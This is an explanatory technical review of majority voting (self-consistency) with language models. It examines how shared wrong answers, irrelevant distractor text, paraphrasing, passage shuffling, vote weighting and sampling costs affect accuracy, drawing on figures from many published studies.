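For the 8B Qwen3 model, voting raised accuracy from 94.8% to 96.4% with reasoning, which cut the error rate by 31%. Without reasoning, it raised accuracy from 84.4% to 89.4%, a 32% cut. The average cuts for the two groups of models were 25.0% and 24.9%, although individual models ranged from 17% to 32%. On the other four benchmarks together, voting cut the error rate more for the reasoning group, by 16% compared with 9%.

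Reasoning also leaves fewer problems on which the spread of the wrong answers matters, which is probably why voting doesn't suffer more. If most samples are correct, the vote is correct however the others are distributed. Althoubi counted the problems on which fewer than half of the samples were correct (three or fewer out of eight). Averaged over the five benchmarks and two Qwen3 sizes, the share of such problems fell from 36.9% without reasoning to 13.6% with it. This count includes problems with no correct samples, on which no vote could succeed.

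The reduction varied widely by benchmark. For the 8B model, the share fell from 79.8% to 17.0% on AIME but only from 47.0% to 33.9% on GPQA-Diamond, where the index was 0.771 with reasoning. Reasoning thus left many GPQA-Diamond questions on which most samples were wrong and the wrong samples usually matched.

When only one to three of the eight samples were correct, the vote still returned the correct answer 14.4% of the time for the models without reasoning and 9.8% of the time for those with it. The lower rate with reasoning is consistent with reasoning making errors more alike, but there were too few such problems to rule out chance (p = 0.10).

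### Lower accuracy on most problems, higher accuracy on average

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Utkarsh Bahuguna measured how often voting lowers accuracy on individual questions. Two small models without reasoning training, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered all 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond, generally 64 times each, at a temperature of 0.7. Bahuguna compared the expected accuracy of one sample with that of a vote over 64.

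Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama, but average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. This can happen because a large vote moves accuracy on most questions close to zero or 100%, and the gains can be larger than the losses.

Suppose that a test has ten questions. On six of them, a sample is correct with probability 0.2 and one particular wrong answer is more likely than the correct one, so a large vote is almost always wrong. On the other four, a sample is correct with probability 0.6, so a large vote is almost always correct. Compared with taking a single sample, voting lowers accuracy by about 20 percentage points on each of the six questions and raises it by about 40 on each of the other four, so average accuracy rises from 36% to about 40%.

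A large vote can lower accuracy on a question by at most 50 points, because the correct answer loses only if another answer is more probable, and its probability must then be below one half. With four options, the correct answer can win with a probability just over 25%, so voting can raise accuracy by almost 75 points. In Bahuguna's results, the largest losses were 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, and the largest gains were 66 and 70.

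The share of questions on which voting does harm can sound worse than it is, because a fall in accuracy from 2% to zero counts the same as a fall from 45% to zero. Average accuracy is the better guide for someone who wants as many correct answers as possible. But Qwen's average gain came entirely from the 47 questions Bahuguna had used to form the hypotheses, and those questions were easier than the rest. On the other 151, Qwen's accuracy was 31.8% both with and without voting. Llama gained on those questions, but its single-sample accuracy was barely better than guessing among four options.

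Bahuguna's figures also show that at least three quarters of the samples gave the same wrong answer on 28 questions for Qwen (14% of the test) and 25 for Llama (13%). When that many samples agreed, their answer was correct on 31 of 59 questions for Qwen and 10 of 35 for Llama. Strong agreement was therefore a poor sign of correctness on this test, which is a problem for methods that stop sampling once enough answers agree.

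### Favourite wrong answers

The samples agree so often because models tend to give certain wrong answers to a question more often than others. Zhang and colleagues simulated votes for GPT-4.1, keeping its observed accuracy on each question but spreading the wrong samples evenly across the wrong answers. These simulations reproduced only 34–55% of the agreement in the votes that GPT-4.1 got wrong. The simulations described earlier, in which each question had its own common wrong answers, came much closer.

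According to Althoubi, GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on GPQA-Diamond when more than 80% of its samples agreed. The GPT-4.1 data came from an audit by Ding (2026). Ding also shuffled the answer options, and the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%. The order of the options doesn't affect which one is correct, so an irrelevant feature of a prompt can push many samples towards the same answer. These figures are approximate because students ran the models independently and didn't record the exact versions.

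Newer models also repeat wrong answers. Bahuguna cites a 2026 study by a different Zhang et al. that tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions. The models answered about nine in ten questions correctly. The team reworded each question without changing its meaning and found that 60% of the errors occurred where at least 80% of the answers agreed. In most of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. The study measured agreement across rewordings rather than repeated samples, but it suggests that some shared errors don't depend on the exact wording of the prompt.

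### Irrelevant steps in worked examples

Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, tested voting with irrelevant text in a different part of the prompt. They left the test question unchanged and added irrelevant statements to the solutions of the worked examples before it, keeping each example's question and final answer the same. In one example, a correct solution to a base-9 addition includes the remark that there are five oceans on Earth.

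The NoRa dataset (short for "noisy rationales") has five tasks. Two involve addition in base 9 and base 11, two involve translating instructions into sequences of actions, and one involves family relationships. Each prompt had three worked examples. The addition examples had eight relevant steps, and the researchers added about two, four or six irrelevant ones. They ran the tasks on GPT-3.5-Turbo at a temperature of 1.

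The scores with irrelevant steps below are averages over the three amounts of irrelevant text:

| Task | Clean, single | Clean, vote | Irrelevant, single | Irrelevant, vote | Drop, single | Drop, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-9 addition | 46.4 | 61.5 | 32.1 | 42.1 | 14.3 | 19.4 |
| Base-11 addition | 23.9 | 33.7 | 14.5 | 18.9 | 9.4 | 14.8 |
| Instructions, equal length | 32.7 | 35.3 | 25.4 | 28.8 | 7.3 | 6.5 |
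| Instructions, longer | 9.2 | 13.0 | 6.5 | 7.7 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| Family relationships | 45.7 | 52.0 | 42.7 | 45.3 | 3.0 | 6.7 |

Voting raised accuracy with irrelevant steps on all five NoRa tasks, but on four of them it raised accuracy on clean prompts by more, so the accuracy drop grew. In the GSM-IC experiment, the drop shrank with every prompt. Differences in clean accuracy may explain why. The chain-of-thought score on clean GSM-IC problems was already high, so voting could add little to it, whereas GPT-3.5-Turbo solved fewer than half of the clean problems on every NoRa task.

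The larger drop doesn't prove that irrelevant steps made the samples share errors. Voting can also widen the accuracy gap between clean and altered prompts when a distractor only makes the correct answer less likely, as happened with the mild distractor at three samples in the earlier calculation. Accuracy scores alone can't distinguish this effect from the samples converging on a new wrong answer.

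Sampling at a temperature of 1 also made voting look more effective than it was. On base-9 addition with clean examples, a single answer scored 46.4% at a temperature of 1 and 61.0% at zero, while the vote scored 61.5%. On base-11 addition with the most irrelevant steps, a single answer scored 10.7% at a temperature of 1 and 17.0% at zero, while the vote scored 15.0%. In these cases, voting did little more than undo the random errors caused by the high temperature. It did slightly better on the equal-length instructions with the fewest irrelevant steps, where it scored 31.0%, compared with 28.6% for a single answer at a temperature of zero.

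Zhou and colleagues also tested false steps, such as incorrect sums, which reduced accuracy on the additions much more. With the most false steps, voting raised accuracy on base-9 addition only from 6.0% for a single answer to 7.5%. On base-11 addition, voting lowered accuracy from 3.6% to 3.3%. False steps are misinformation rather than distractors, but they illustrate how little voting can help when the prompt makes correct answers rare.

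### Long documents

In *Self-Consistency Falls Short! The Adverse Effects of Positional Bias on Long-Context Problems* (2024), Adam Byerly and Daniel Khashabi compared greedy decoding with methods that draw eight samples at a temperature of 1. They tested eight models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, on seven datasets of summaries and questions.

Sampling gave a statistically significant improvement in only three of the 56 combinations of model and dataset. GPT-4o gained 3.3 points on questions about scientific papers. On questions that require facts from several documents, GPT-4o-mini gained 2.8 points and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained 4.6. None of these gains came from majority voting, which the researchers used only on the 2,086 questions in QuALITY, where it didn't significantly improve any of the eight models.

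Byerly and Khashabi conclude that sampling several answers harms performance. Their evidence comes mainly from summaries, where a score based on word overlap fell in 19 of 24 cases. When GPT-4o graded the same summaries for quality, scores fell significantly in only five.

One study attributes the lack of improvement from majority voting to position bias, a tendency to rely too much on certain parts of a long prompt. If a model overlooks a document because of its position in the middle of the prompt, it will probably do so in every sample. To test this, the researchers placed one document containing the answer among others without it, and changed its position. With Qwen2.5-7B, more samples slightly raised accuracy when the model had to answer the question, but lowered it when the model had to identify the right document.

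Position bias could explain why the samples all fail on the same question, but their wrong answers may still differ. A model that misses the relevant document might guess differently each time, and a few correct guesses could then win the vote. The study also didn't focus on answers with written-out reasoning, where voting has worked best.

### Whether distractors scatter or concentrate answers

None of these experiments compares the collision index of the same problems with and without distractors, so how distractors affect shared errors remains uncertain. The indirect evidence is mixed. In the GSM-IC experiment, voting removed more than half of greedy decoding's errors with the chain-of-thought prompt, so the correct answer was probably still the most common one on many of the affected problems. In Akimitsu's economics exam, the red herring made answers slightly more variable for reasoning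 models and slightly less variable for models with no reasoning mode.

Lee and colleagues found a sign of greater variety in NoisyBench. They added zero to ten hard negatives to each question and measured the entropy of the ten highest-entropy tokens in each response. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. It rose steadily with the number of hard negatives, so the model was less certain how to continue at those points.

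Token entropy doesn't show how the final answers are distributed, because a model's wording can vary between samples while its answer stays the same. In Bahuguna's sample of Qwen2.5-7B responses, average entropy was 0.22 nats (a unit of information) over the whole response but only 0.05 at the token that gave the answer. Lee and colleagues focus on the ten most uncertain tokens, which reduces the influence of routine wording, but those tokens may still come from anywhere in the reasoning.

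Even the entropy of the final answers would not settle the question, as two of the distractors from the earlier worked examples show:

| Prompt | Entropy of the final answers, in nats | Collision index among wrong answers | Outcome of a large vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, 0.9 against one rival at 0.1 | 0.33 | 1 | Correct |
| Scattering distractor, 0.4 against six rivals at 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.17 | Correct |
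| Concentrating distractor, 0.4 against one rival at 0.6 | 0.67 | 1 | Wrong |

Entropy rises with both distractors, but voting corrects the errors from only one of them. The index distinguishes the two distractors, but it is also 1 on the clean problem, where the vote is correct. An experiment should therefore report the index along with the probabilities of the correct answer and the most common wrong answer.

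The type of distractor probably matters more than its presence. Random documents don't point to an obvious wrong answer, so they seem less likely to cause shared errors than a sentence that leads to one particular miscalculation. Reasoning might make samples agree on such a miscalculation more often, given Althoubi's results, but those results came from prompts without distractors.

### Sentences chosen because they mislead

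Most of the GSM-IC results average over many added sentences, some of them harmless. An attacker who could choose the sentence would lower accuracy much more. Macro accuracy gives a rough idea of how much, because it effectively scores each problem on its most harmful version. With the chain-of-thought prompt, voting scored 30% on this measure, compared with 88.1% over all versions.

Part of the fall from 88.1% to 30% is due to chance. If the correct answer has only a small lead over a wrong one, a vote over 20 samples will sometimes choose the wrong one, and picking the worst of about 40 versions selects those cases. New samples for the selected versions would probably score above 30%.

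The method for choosing misleading sentences also affects the result. Choosing sentences that make one greedy answer wrong can favour voting, because the correct answer may still be the most common among 20 samples. The search in *Breaking Focus* was biased against voting, because it guaranteed that a vote over the same samples would fail. A fair test would use one set of samples to choose the sentences and a new set for the vote.

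The hard negatives in NoisyBench show that misleading text can sharply reduce the chance that any sample is correct. On the benchmark's social-bias questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 93.0% without distractors, 87.0% with random documents and 85.0% with random chats, but 33.7% with hard negatives. If Lee and colleagues used their default of eight samples here, all eight were wrong on about two thirds of the questions, and a vote over them could not have scored above 33.7%. Each question has three options, two of them wrong, so whenever all eight samples were wrong, at least four must have given the same wrong answer.

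This result may not carry over to ordinary distractors. For many of the social-bias questions, the correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information. A passage that seems to supply the missing detail may work more like false information than irrelevant text, even though the researchers tried to filter out passages that changed the correct answer.

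## Changing the input or the weight of each vote

Drawing more samples from the same prompt cannot correct an error that the samples share. A developer can instead vary the prompt between samples, so that a distractor does not affect every vote in the same way, or keep the prompt and change how much each vote counts. Most tests of either approach have used problems without added irrelevant text.

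If the samples are divided evenly among K versions of a prompt, x_1 to x_K, the vote converges on the answer with the highest average probability:

(1/K) × Σ p(a | x_k), summed over k from 1 to K.

Suppose a distractor leaves the correct answer with a probability of 0.4 and a single wrong answer with 0.6. If a second version of the prompt gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8, its average across the two versions is 0.6, and a vote over many samples picks it. If the second version gives it only 0.5, the average is 0.45 and the vote is still wrong. Rewording the prompt corrects the vote only if it weakens the distractor's effect enough to bring the average above 0.5.

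### Paraphrasing the question

In *Paraphrase and Solve*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that built NoRa, tested voting over paraphrases of maths problems. The model writes K paraphrases of a problem and answers each one N/K times, and the vote counts all N answers. They kept N at 40, so any gain over a plain vote comes from the variety of wordings rather than from extra answers. *RM-PoT* (2025) divides its samples over reworded problems for the same reason.

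Paraphrasing a problem can remove an error that most samples share. In one problem, Jenna has four roommates, they split a $100 monthly electricity bill equally, and the question is how much each roommate pays per year. With the original wording, 80% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's samples gave $300, which is the yearly bill divided by four instead of five. In a paraphrase, Jenna shares an apartment with four other people, and the vote returned the correct $240.

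The average effect was much smaller. These are GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores without worked solutions in the prompt:

| Benchmark | Plain vote | One paraphrase | Eight paraphrases | Eight, guided by examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.3 | 72.2 | 79.3 | 80.2 |
| AQuA | 66.9 | 63.4 | 68.1 | 69.7 |
| MATH | 59.0 | 55.0 | 59.5 | 60.0 |
| MMLU (mathematics) | 52.8 | 48.4 | 55.6 | 56.5 |

Replacing the original problem with a single paraphrase lowered accuracy by about four points. Spreading the votes over eight paraphrases beat a plain vote, but only by 0.5 to 3.0 points on at most 300 problems per benchmark. For the last column, the researchers showed the model earlier paraphrases that had raised the share of correct samples by at least 30 points. Finding such paraphrases requires some problems with known answers. With GPT-4, the method solved at most four more problems out of 100 on any benchmark.

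Zhou and colleagues report larger gains on hard problems, where no more than half of the original samples were correct. On GSM8K, accuracy on these problems rose from 24.5% to 39.4% with eight plain paraphrases. This comparison favours paraphrasing because the samples used to identify the hard problems also determined the plain vote's score. A second plain vote, with new samples, would probably have scored higher than the first. The overall scores also imply that accuracy on the remaining problems fell from 100% to about 97.5%.

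Paraphrasing is unreliable for individual problems. In a pilot test on GSM8K, 11.7% of paraphrases raised the share of correct samples by more than 25 percentage points, and 13% lowered it by more than 25. Zhou and colleagues suggest that voting still improves accuracy because good paraphrases concentrate the samples on the correct answer, while bad ones mostly spread them across different answers. A distractor could prevent this improvement if it led to the same wrong answer in most wordings.

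A paraphrase keeps the distractor if it is faithful to the original, and careless paraphrasing can also drop a fact needed to answer the question. In one problem, Howie buys two cupcakes each for himself, his teacher and 25 classmates, for a total of 54. The paraphrase left out how many cupcakes each person gets. The share of correct samples fell from 80% to 25%, and the vote returned 27, the number of people.

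### Reordering passages

When a passage's position in a long prompt causes errors, a developer can shuffle the passages between samples. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Found in the Middle*, tested this on list-ordering tasks, such as sorting passages by their relevance to a query. Their method, permutation self-consistency, shuffles the list 20 times, has the model order each version, and combines the 20 rankings.

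A plain vote over whole rankings would rarely work, because two long rankings seldom match exactly. The method instead chooses the ranking σ that minimises

Σ d(σ_i, σ), summed over the sampled rankings σ_i,

where d is the Kendall tau distance, the number of pairs of items that two rankings put in opposite orders. Suppose that the correct order of three passages is B, C, A, and that three runs return B-C-A, C-B-A and B-A-C. The first is one swapped pair away from each of the others, a total distance of 2, and no other order has a total below 3. The method returns the correct order even though two of the three runs contain a mistake.

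When GPT-4 sorted ten arithmetic expressions, shuffling raised its score from 83.5 to 89.6, where 100 is a perfect order and zero is no better than chance. On passage ranking, the combined ranking beat the typical single run in 14 of 16 comparisons. Both losses came from a model whose training had already made it less sensitive to order. Sampling at a higher temperature without shuffling helped little, so the useful variety came from shuffling the input.

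Tang and colleagues prove that the method converges on the true order if each run puts some randomly chosen items in the right order and places the rest at random. Shuffling therefore helps with mistakes that depend on an item's position in the input. If a model ranks an irrelevant passage first wherever it appears, because the passage shares many words with the query, the model will make the same mistake after every shuffle. The experiments combined rankings, so they do not show how much shuffling would improve a vote over answers to questions.

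### Answering from each passage separately

A system that answers from retrieved documents can give the model one passage at a time, as RobustRAG does to defend against planted documents. The model answers the question from each passage or reports that the passage contains no answer, and the system then combines the answers. A misleading passage can affect only the answer drawn from it.

Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened, and the system retrieves five passages. Four give the year as 1932, and the fifth describes a nearby bridge that opened in 1936. If the model reads all five together and answers 1936 in 60% of samples, a vote over 21 samples is right only 17% of the time.

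Now let the model read each passage alone. The fifth passage always produces a vote for 1936. Suppose that each of the others produces 1932 with probability 0.9 and, in the worst case, 1936 otherwise. The vote is right if at least three of these four answers are right:

0.9⁴ + 4 × 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.656 + 0.292 = 0.948.

Five calls now give the right answer about 95% of the time. The improvement depends on repetition among the passages. If only one of the five gave the year 1932 and three gave no year, the vote would be tied at one each.

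The method fails when answering the question requires combining two passages. Suppose the user asks where the bridge's designer was born. One passage names the designer, a second gives her birthplace without mentioning the bridge, and a third gives the birthplace of the person who designed a nearby bridge. Neither of the first two passages can answer the question alone. If the model confuses the two bridges when it reads the third, the wrong birthplace gets the only vote and wins.

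Giving the model two passages at a time doesn't reliably solve this. Five passages form ten pairs. Only one pair contains both needed facts, while four include the misleading passage, so the correct answer could lose by four votes to one. Reading all five together at least lets the model connect the right two.

### Deleting parts at random

Random deletion is a compromise between using the full prompt and using each passage alone. Each sample receives a different random selection of the sentences or passages, and the system takes a vote over the answers. Unlike filtering, this doesn't require deciding which parts are irrelevant.

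Suppose a question needs two facts, the prompt also contains a distractor, and each of the three has an even chance of being kept in each sample. Both facts then remain in a quarter of the samples, and half of that quarter also includes the distractor. If the model answers correctly with probability 0.9 without the distractor and 0.4 with it, its average accuracy over this quarter is 0.65. A vote over these samples would correct an error that a vote over the full prompt, where accuracy is 0.4, would reinforce.

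That result assumes the model declines to answer when a fact is missing. In three-eighths of all samples, the distractor remains in the input and at least one needed fact is missing. If the model uses the distractor in these samples and gives the same wrong answer each time, that answer receives about 46% of the votes and the correct one about 16%.

Deleting fewer parts keeps more of the essential facts but also keeps the distractor more often. If each part survives with probability 0.8, both facts are present in 64% of samples, but only 13% contain both facts and no distractor. The more essential facts a problem has, the fewer samples contain them all. With five facts, each deleted with probability 0.5, about 3% of samples do.

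### Weighting votes by confidence

Reweighting the votes takes less compute than changing the input because it can reuse answers already sampled. One option is to give more weight to answers in which the model seems confident. Wang and colleagues tried this when they introduced self-consistency, weighting each sample by the probability the model assigned to it. Accuracy was very similar to that of a plain vote.

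Althoubi tested confidence weighting much more broadly, using seven methods and eight samples per problem. Six methods each weighted votes by one signal from the model's output, such as the probability of the answer, the length of the reasoning or the number of hedging words. The seventh combined all six signals. Each method was tested with eight models on five benchmarks, giving 280 combinations.

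No combination was significantly better than plain voting after a correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because about 14 of 280 tests should fall below the usual threshold of p = 0.05 by chance alone. Only five did, and the smallest p-value was 0.016. The correction that Althoubi used lowers the threshold to about 0.0002.

Weighted and plain voting agreed in 98.5% of cases. When they disagreed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. If the plain vote was right in all the other disagreements, weighting raised overall accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points. Weighting rarely changes the outcome because the weights must differ enough to outweigh the difference in vote counts. For example, if five samples give one answer and three give another, the three win only if their average weight is more than two-thirds higher than that of the five.

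Confidence can also be a poor guide to which answer is correct. Althoubi found that when the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave its answer a higher probability, the answer was more likely to be right with reasoning switched off, but more likely to be wrong with reasoning switched on. The model may commit to an answer during its reasoning, well before stating it, in which case the final probability mainly reflects that commitment. A model distracted by irrelevant text could be just as committed to its answer, although Althoubi added no such text.

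### Ranking the candidate answers

Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, do report gains from a different count. They trained a small ranking model on questions with known answers. It scores each candidate answer on five features:

- the length of the answer;
- its number of votes, divided by the votes for the most common answer;
- its closeness in meaning to the average of all the sampled answers;
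- whether any step in the reasoning strays from the rest;
- how much the chains that reach the answer have in common along the way.

With 99 samples from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the ranker raised accuracy over plain voting by 6.8% on PopQA (a set of factual questions), 8.0% on HotpotQA and 3.6% on MATH-500. These are relative gains, so a rise from 50% to 53.4% would count as 6.8%. On PopQA, the ranker needed only 18 samples to beat a plain vote over 99.

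Differences in design could explain why this method gained and confidence weighting did not. The ranker compares candidates with one another, whereas most of Althoubi's weights are based on each sample alone. The ranker's largest gains also came on questions with free-text answers, where different wordings of the same answer can split a plain vote. Comparing answers by meaning could repair some of those splits, but would help little with numbers or multiple-choice options. Training also matters, because Althoubi fitted the combined signal on MATH-500 and found that it predicted correctness no better than simple agreement on the other four benchmarks.

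The ranker seems poorly suited to correcting an error that most samples share. The shared wrong answer has the highest vote ratio and lies close to the average in meaning, and the many chains that lead to it can resemble one another. The experiment did not test this with distractors. HotpotQA normally supplies passages, some of them irrelevant, but Marina and colleagues gave the model only the questions.

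### Overriding the majority

A majority vote can only choose among the answers already sampled. On GSM-IC, the correct answer was almost always among them, but *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) found much less room for improvement on harder problems. Three open reasoning models answered 150 competition mathematics questions, with 16 samples per vote. The vote was right 78.4% of the time, and the correct answer was among the samples in only 43% of the cases where the vote was wrong.

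They therefore obtained eight more answers and replaced the majority answer when at least k of the new answers agreed on a different one. If this rule corrects R wrong majority answers and replaces D correct ones with wrong answers over N cases, accuracy changes by (R − D)/N. Reporting R and D separately shows how many correct answers were lost, even when accuracy rises overall.

When the extra answers came from more reasoning by the same model, they rarely overturned the vote, and never when seven or more had to agree, as the probability model predicts. Programs the language model wrote did better. With five in agreement, they corrected 2.8 votes per 100 and turned 0.7 from right to wrong. With six, they corrected 2.6 and turned none wrong.

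Ma and Zhang changed how the model solved the problem, while Althoubi only reweighted existing answers. But a program can include an irrelevant number as easily as a written chain of reasoning can. In the GSM-IC experiment, the program prompt had the largest accuracy drop of the four prompts, with and without voting, so the gains from programs on clean competition problems may not carry over to problems with distractors.

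### Favouring shorter reasoning

Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, noticed that a reasoning model's correct solutions to a question tend to be shorter than its incorrect ones. Their shortest majority vote groups the samples by answer and gives answer i the score

s_i = c_i / log l_i,

where c_i is the number of samples with that answer and l_i is their average length. The answer with the highest score wins.

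The logarithm makes length count for very little. Suppose that eight samples give one answer with an average length of 16,000 tokens and seven give another. The second answer wins only if its chains average fewer than 16,000^(7/8), or about 4,800 tokens. In practice, the formula mainly settles ties and very close votes. With 16 samples, it had small and mixed effects on 90 AIME problems:

| Model | Plain vote | Shortest majority vote |
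|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-32B | 72.9 | 73.8 |
| R1-Distill-14B | 71.8 | 71.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 40.0 | 42.2 |
| QwQ | 51.3 | 50.9 |
| LIMO | 68.9 | 70.0 |

On GPQA-Diamond, no model gained more than 0.6 points. Zeng and colleagues call the method substantially better than plain voting, but these figures don't support that claim.

The rule might help with distracted reasoning if using a distractor adds steps. The least-to-most answer to the altered age problem fits this idea because it contains long, faulty algebra about the father. But the other wrong answers to that problem came from subtracting six instead of adding it, which takes no extra steps. A correct chain could also be longer than a wrong one if the model explains why a sentence is irrelevant. Zeng and colleagues did not test the method on problems with added irrelevant text.

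### Checking each step during a search

Voting uses only finished answers, so it cannot stop a reasoning chain when a distractor enters. The tree search that Yang and colleagues tested on GSM-DC can drop such a chain early, because a second model scores every partial solution. With four candidates and a branching factor of two, the search keeps the best two partial solutions and continues each in two ways until a solution is complete.

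The scoring model was trained on about 6,000 problems. A program found the first mistake in a solution and marked that step and all later ones as bad. Calculating a quantity that the question doesn't need counted as a mistake, even if the arithmetic was right. The training therefore targeted distraction directly, unlike any of the vote weights above.

The researchers ran the search on five versions of a small Llama model, trained with different amounts of irrelevant text. On problems longer than those in training, the search raised accuracy by at least 2.6 percentage points, and the most accurate version rose from 18.6% to 24.2%. On problems of lengths seen in training, the gains were 0.5 to 4.3 points.

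Yang and colleagues did not compare the search with a majority vote over a similar number of samples, so part of the gain could come from generating more candidates. The scoring model also reads the distractors, and if it rejects the only correct partial solution, the search cannot return to it. Labels that identify the first irrelevant step are much harder to obtain outside synthetic problems.

### Voting across different models

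Different models might make different mistakes, so another option is to give each model one vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 90.5%. Three other models also beat the vote.

Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help. It does not help someone who already knows which model is best, but the vote beat 11 of the 15 models and scored almost ten points above their average of 74.6%. They attribute the vote's shortfall to shared errors, since the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote also gave the weakest model, at 57.7%, the same weight as the strongest. They did not test a vote among the best few models, which would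 have helped to separate the effects of shared errors and equal weighting.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the researchers take as a sign that the models collectively know the answers. But guessing inflates this figure, as it does recall at N. If 15 models each chose at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of the questions.

Ma and Zhang's results also support using the stronger model. When they let a stronger model override the weakest model's vote, accuracy rose at some settings but stayed below that of the stronger model alone, even when that model had only eight samples. Combining the two stronger models had no clear advantage over using the better one alone.

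Neither study added distractors. Voting across models could be more useful with distractors if they mislead each model on different questions. *The Illusion of Robustness* gives some evidence that meaningless text does this, since the questions affected by made-up words were uncorrelated between models on MMLU-Pro. Passages that seem to belong to the problem may affect models more uniformly, since Akimitsu's red herring lowered nearly every model's score. However, lower overall scores don't show whether the models failed on the same questions or gave the same wrong answers.

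## What voting costs, and whether longer reasoning is a better use of compute

Every sample in a vote costs money, and irrelevant text adds to the cost because the model has to process it. A developer can limit the cost by processing the prompt once for all the samples or by stopping once enough answers agree. The same money could instead pay for one longer chain of reasoning, which gives the model more chances to rule out an irrelevant passage but also to use it.

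### The price of N samples

Providers usually charge one price for input tokens, which make up the prompt, and a higher one for output tokens, which the model generates. Let the prompt have I input tokens at a price of p each, and let each answer have O output tokens at a price of q each. If the provider charges for the prompt with every sample, N samples cost

N × (I × p + O × q).

If the provider charges for the prompt only once, they cost

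I × p + N × O × q.

Suppose, for illustration, that input costs $2 per million tokens and output costs $10, that the prompt has 10,000 tokens, and that each answer has 1,000, including its reasoning. One answer then costs $0.03, of which $0.02 is for the prompt and $0.01 for the output. Twenty answers cost $0.60 if each is a separate call, but $0.22 if the provider charges for the prompt only once.

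Prompt caching falls between the two cases. The provider stores the processed prompt and charges a fraction r of the normal input price each time a later call reuses it, so the cost is

I × p × [1 + r × (N − 1)] + N × O × q.

With r = 0.1, the 20 answers cost about $0.26. The discount and the conditions for getting it depend on the provider, so the formula should use the provider's current terms. If a developer sends all 20 calls at once, the provider may not store the prompt from one call soon enough for the others to reuse it.

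If 9,000 of the 10,000 prompt tokens are irrelevant, they account for $0.36 of the $0.60 cost of 20 separate calls. If the provider charges for the prompt only once, they add less than two cents to the cost of the vote.

How the provider charges for prompts also affects whether filtering the prompt first saves money. Rewriting the 10,000-token prompt into 1,000 tokens costs $0.03. Twenty separate calls with the shorter prompt bring the total to $0.27, less than half the cost of voting on the original. If the provider charges for each prompt only once, filtering and voting cost about $0.23, slightly more than voting alone, so filtering would be worthwhile only if it improved accuracy.

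With reasoning models, output can account for most of the cost. If each answer in the example took 10,000 tokens instead of 1,000, the 20 separate calls would cost $2.40. A cap on output limits the cost, but a response cut off at the cap may contain no answer to count. Bahuguna ran into this problem when trying to include reasoning models in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*. Qwen3.5-9B gave no answers to eight science questions with a cap of 4,096 tokens, and answered 59% of the time with a cap of 8,192. MiniMax-M2.7 answered only 65% of the time with a cap of 16,384.

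### Compute and waiting time

The bill is only a rough guide to the compute used. Sharing a prompt across samples avoids processing it repeatedly, but the model still generates each sample's tokens separately, so generation work grows in proportion to the number of samples. A long prompt also adds work to every generated token, because attention covers the whole prompt.

Waiting time need not grow much with N, since the chains can run at the same time. Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, measure it by the length of the longest chain. If the hardware can run all 20 chains together, a vote takes as long as its slowest chain, which can still be a noticeable delay. If each chain independently has a 5% chance of exceeding 3,000 tokens, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 will.

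A developer can stop waiting for the slowest chains, without changing the result, once the leading answer is ahead by more votes than there are chains still running. With 20 chains, the developer can always stop when one answer has 11 votes. If samples arrive one at a time and each is correct with probability 0.9, reaching 11 votes takes about 12 samples on average, which saves about 40% of the samples.

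### Diminishing returns

In the earlier example of a mild distractor, each sample was correct with probability 0.6 and there was one wrong answer. Combining those accuracies with the prices above gives the cost of each additional correct answer, compared with taking a single sample:

| Samples | Accuracy | Cost, prompt charged each time | Per extra correct answer | Cost, prompt charged once | Per extra correct answer |
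|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | $0.03 | – | $0.03 | – |
| 3 | 0.648 | $0.09 | $1.25 | $0.05 | $0.42 |
| 5 | 0.683 | $0.15 | $1.45 | $0.07 | $0.48 |
| 21 | 0.826 | $0.63 | $2.66 | $0.23 | $0.89 |

Each extra correct answer takes about twice as much compute with 21 samples as with three. Whether that is too much depends on how serious a mistake would be. If a distractor makes a wrong answer more probable than the correct one, the extra samples use just as much compute but lower accuracy.

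The gains from extra samples shrink much faster when the model is nearly always right. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, sampled up to 15 answers from Gemini-2.5-Pro on MATH-500. Accuracy was 98% with one answer, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15. Going from one answer to three therefore took about 170 extra samples for each additional correct answer, while going from three to 15 took 3,000. Still, going from one answer to 15 cut the error rate by four-fifths, from 2% to 0.4%, which could justify the extra compute where mistakes have serious consequences.

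Taking 20 samples from the smaller Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite raised its accuracy on HotpotQA by 0.4%, or about one question in the 250 tested, and used about 20 times as many tokens. On MATH-500, the same model's accuracy peaked at around ten samples and declined slightly after 15. Loo concludes that extra samples add noise to problems the model already solves. In an ordinary majority vote, extra samples would not lower accuracy on problems the model usually gets right. But here a second model read the samples and chose the most consistent answer, and it might have done worse with more text to read. The decline may also be due to chance, given the small number of questions.

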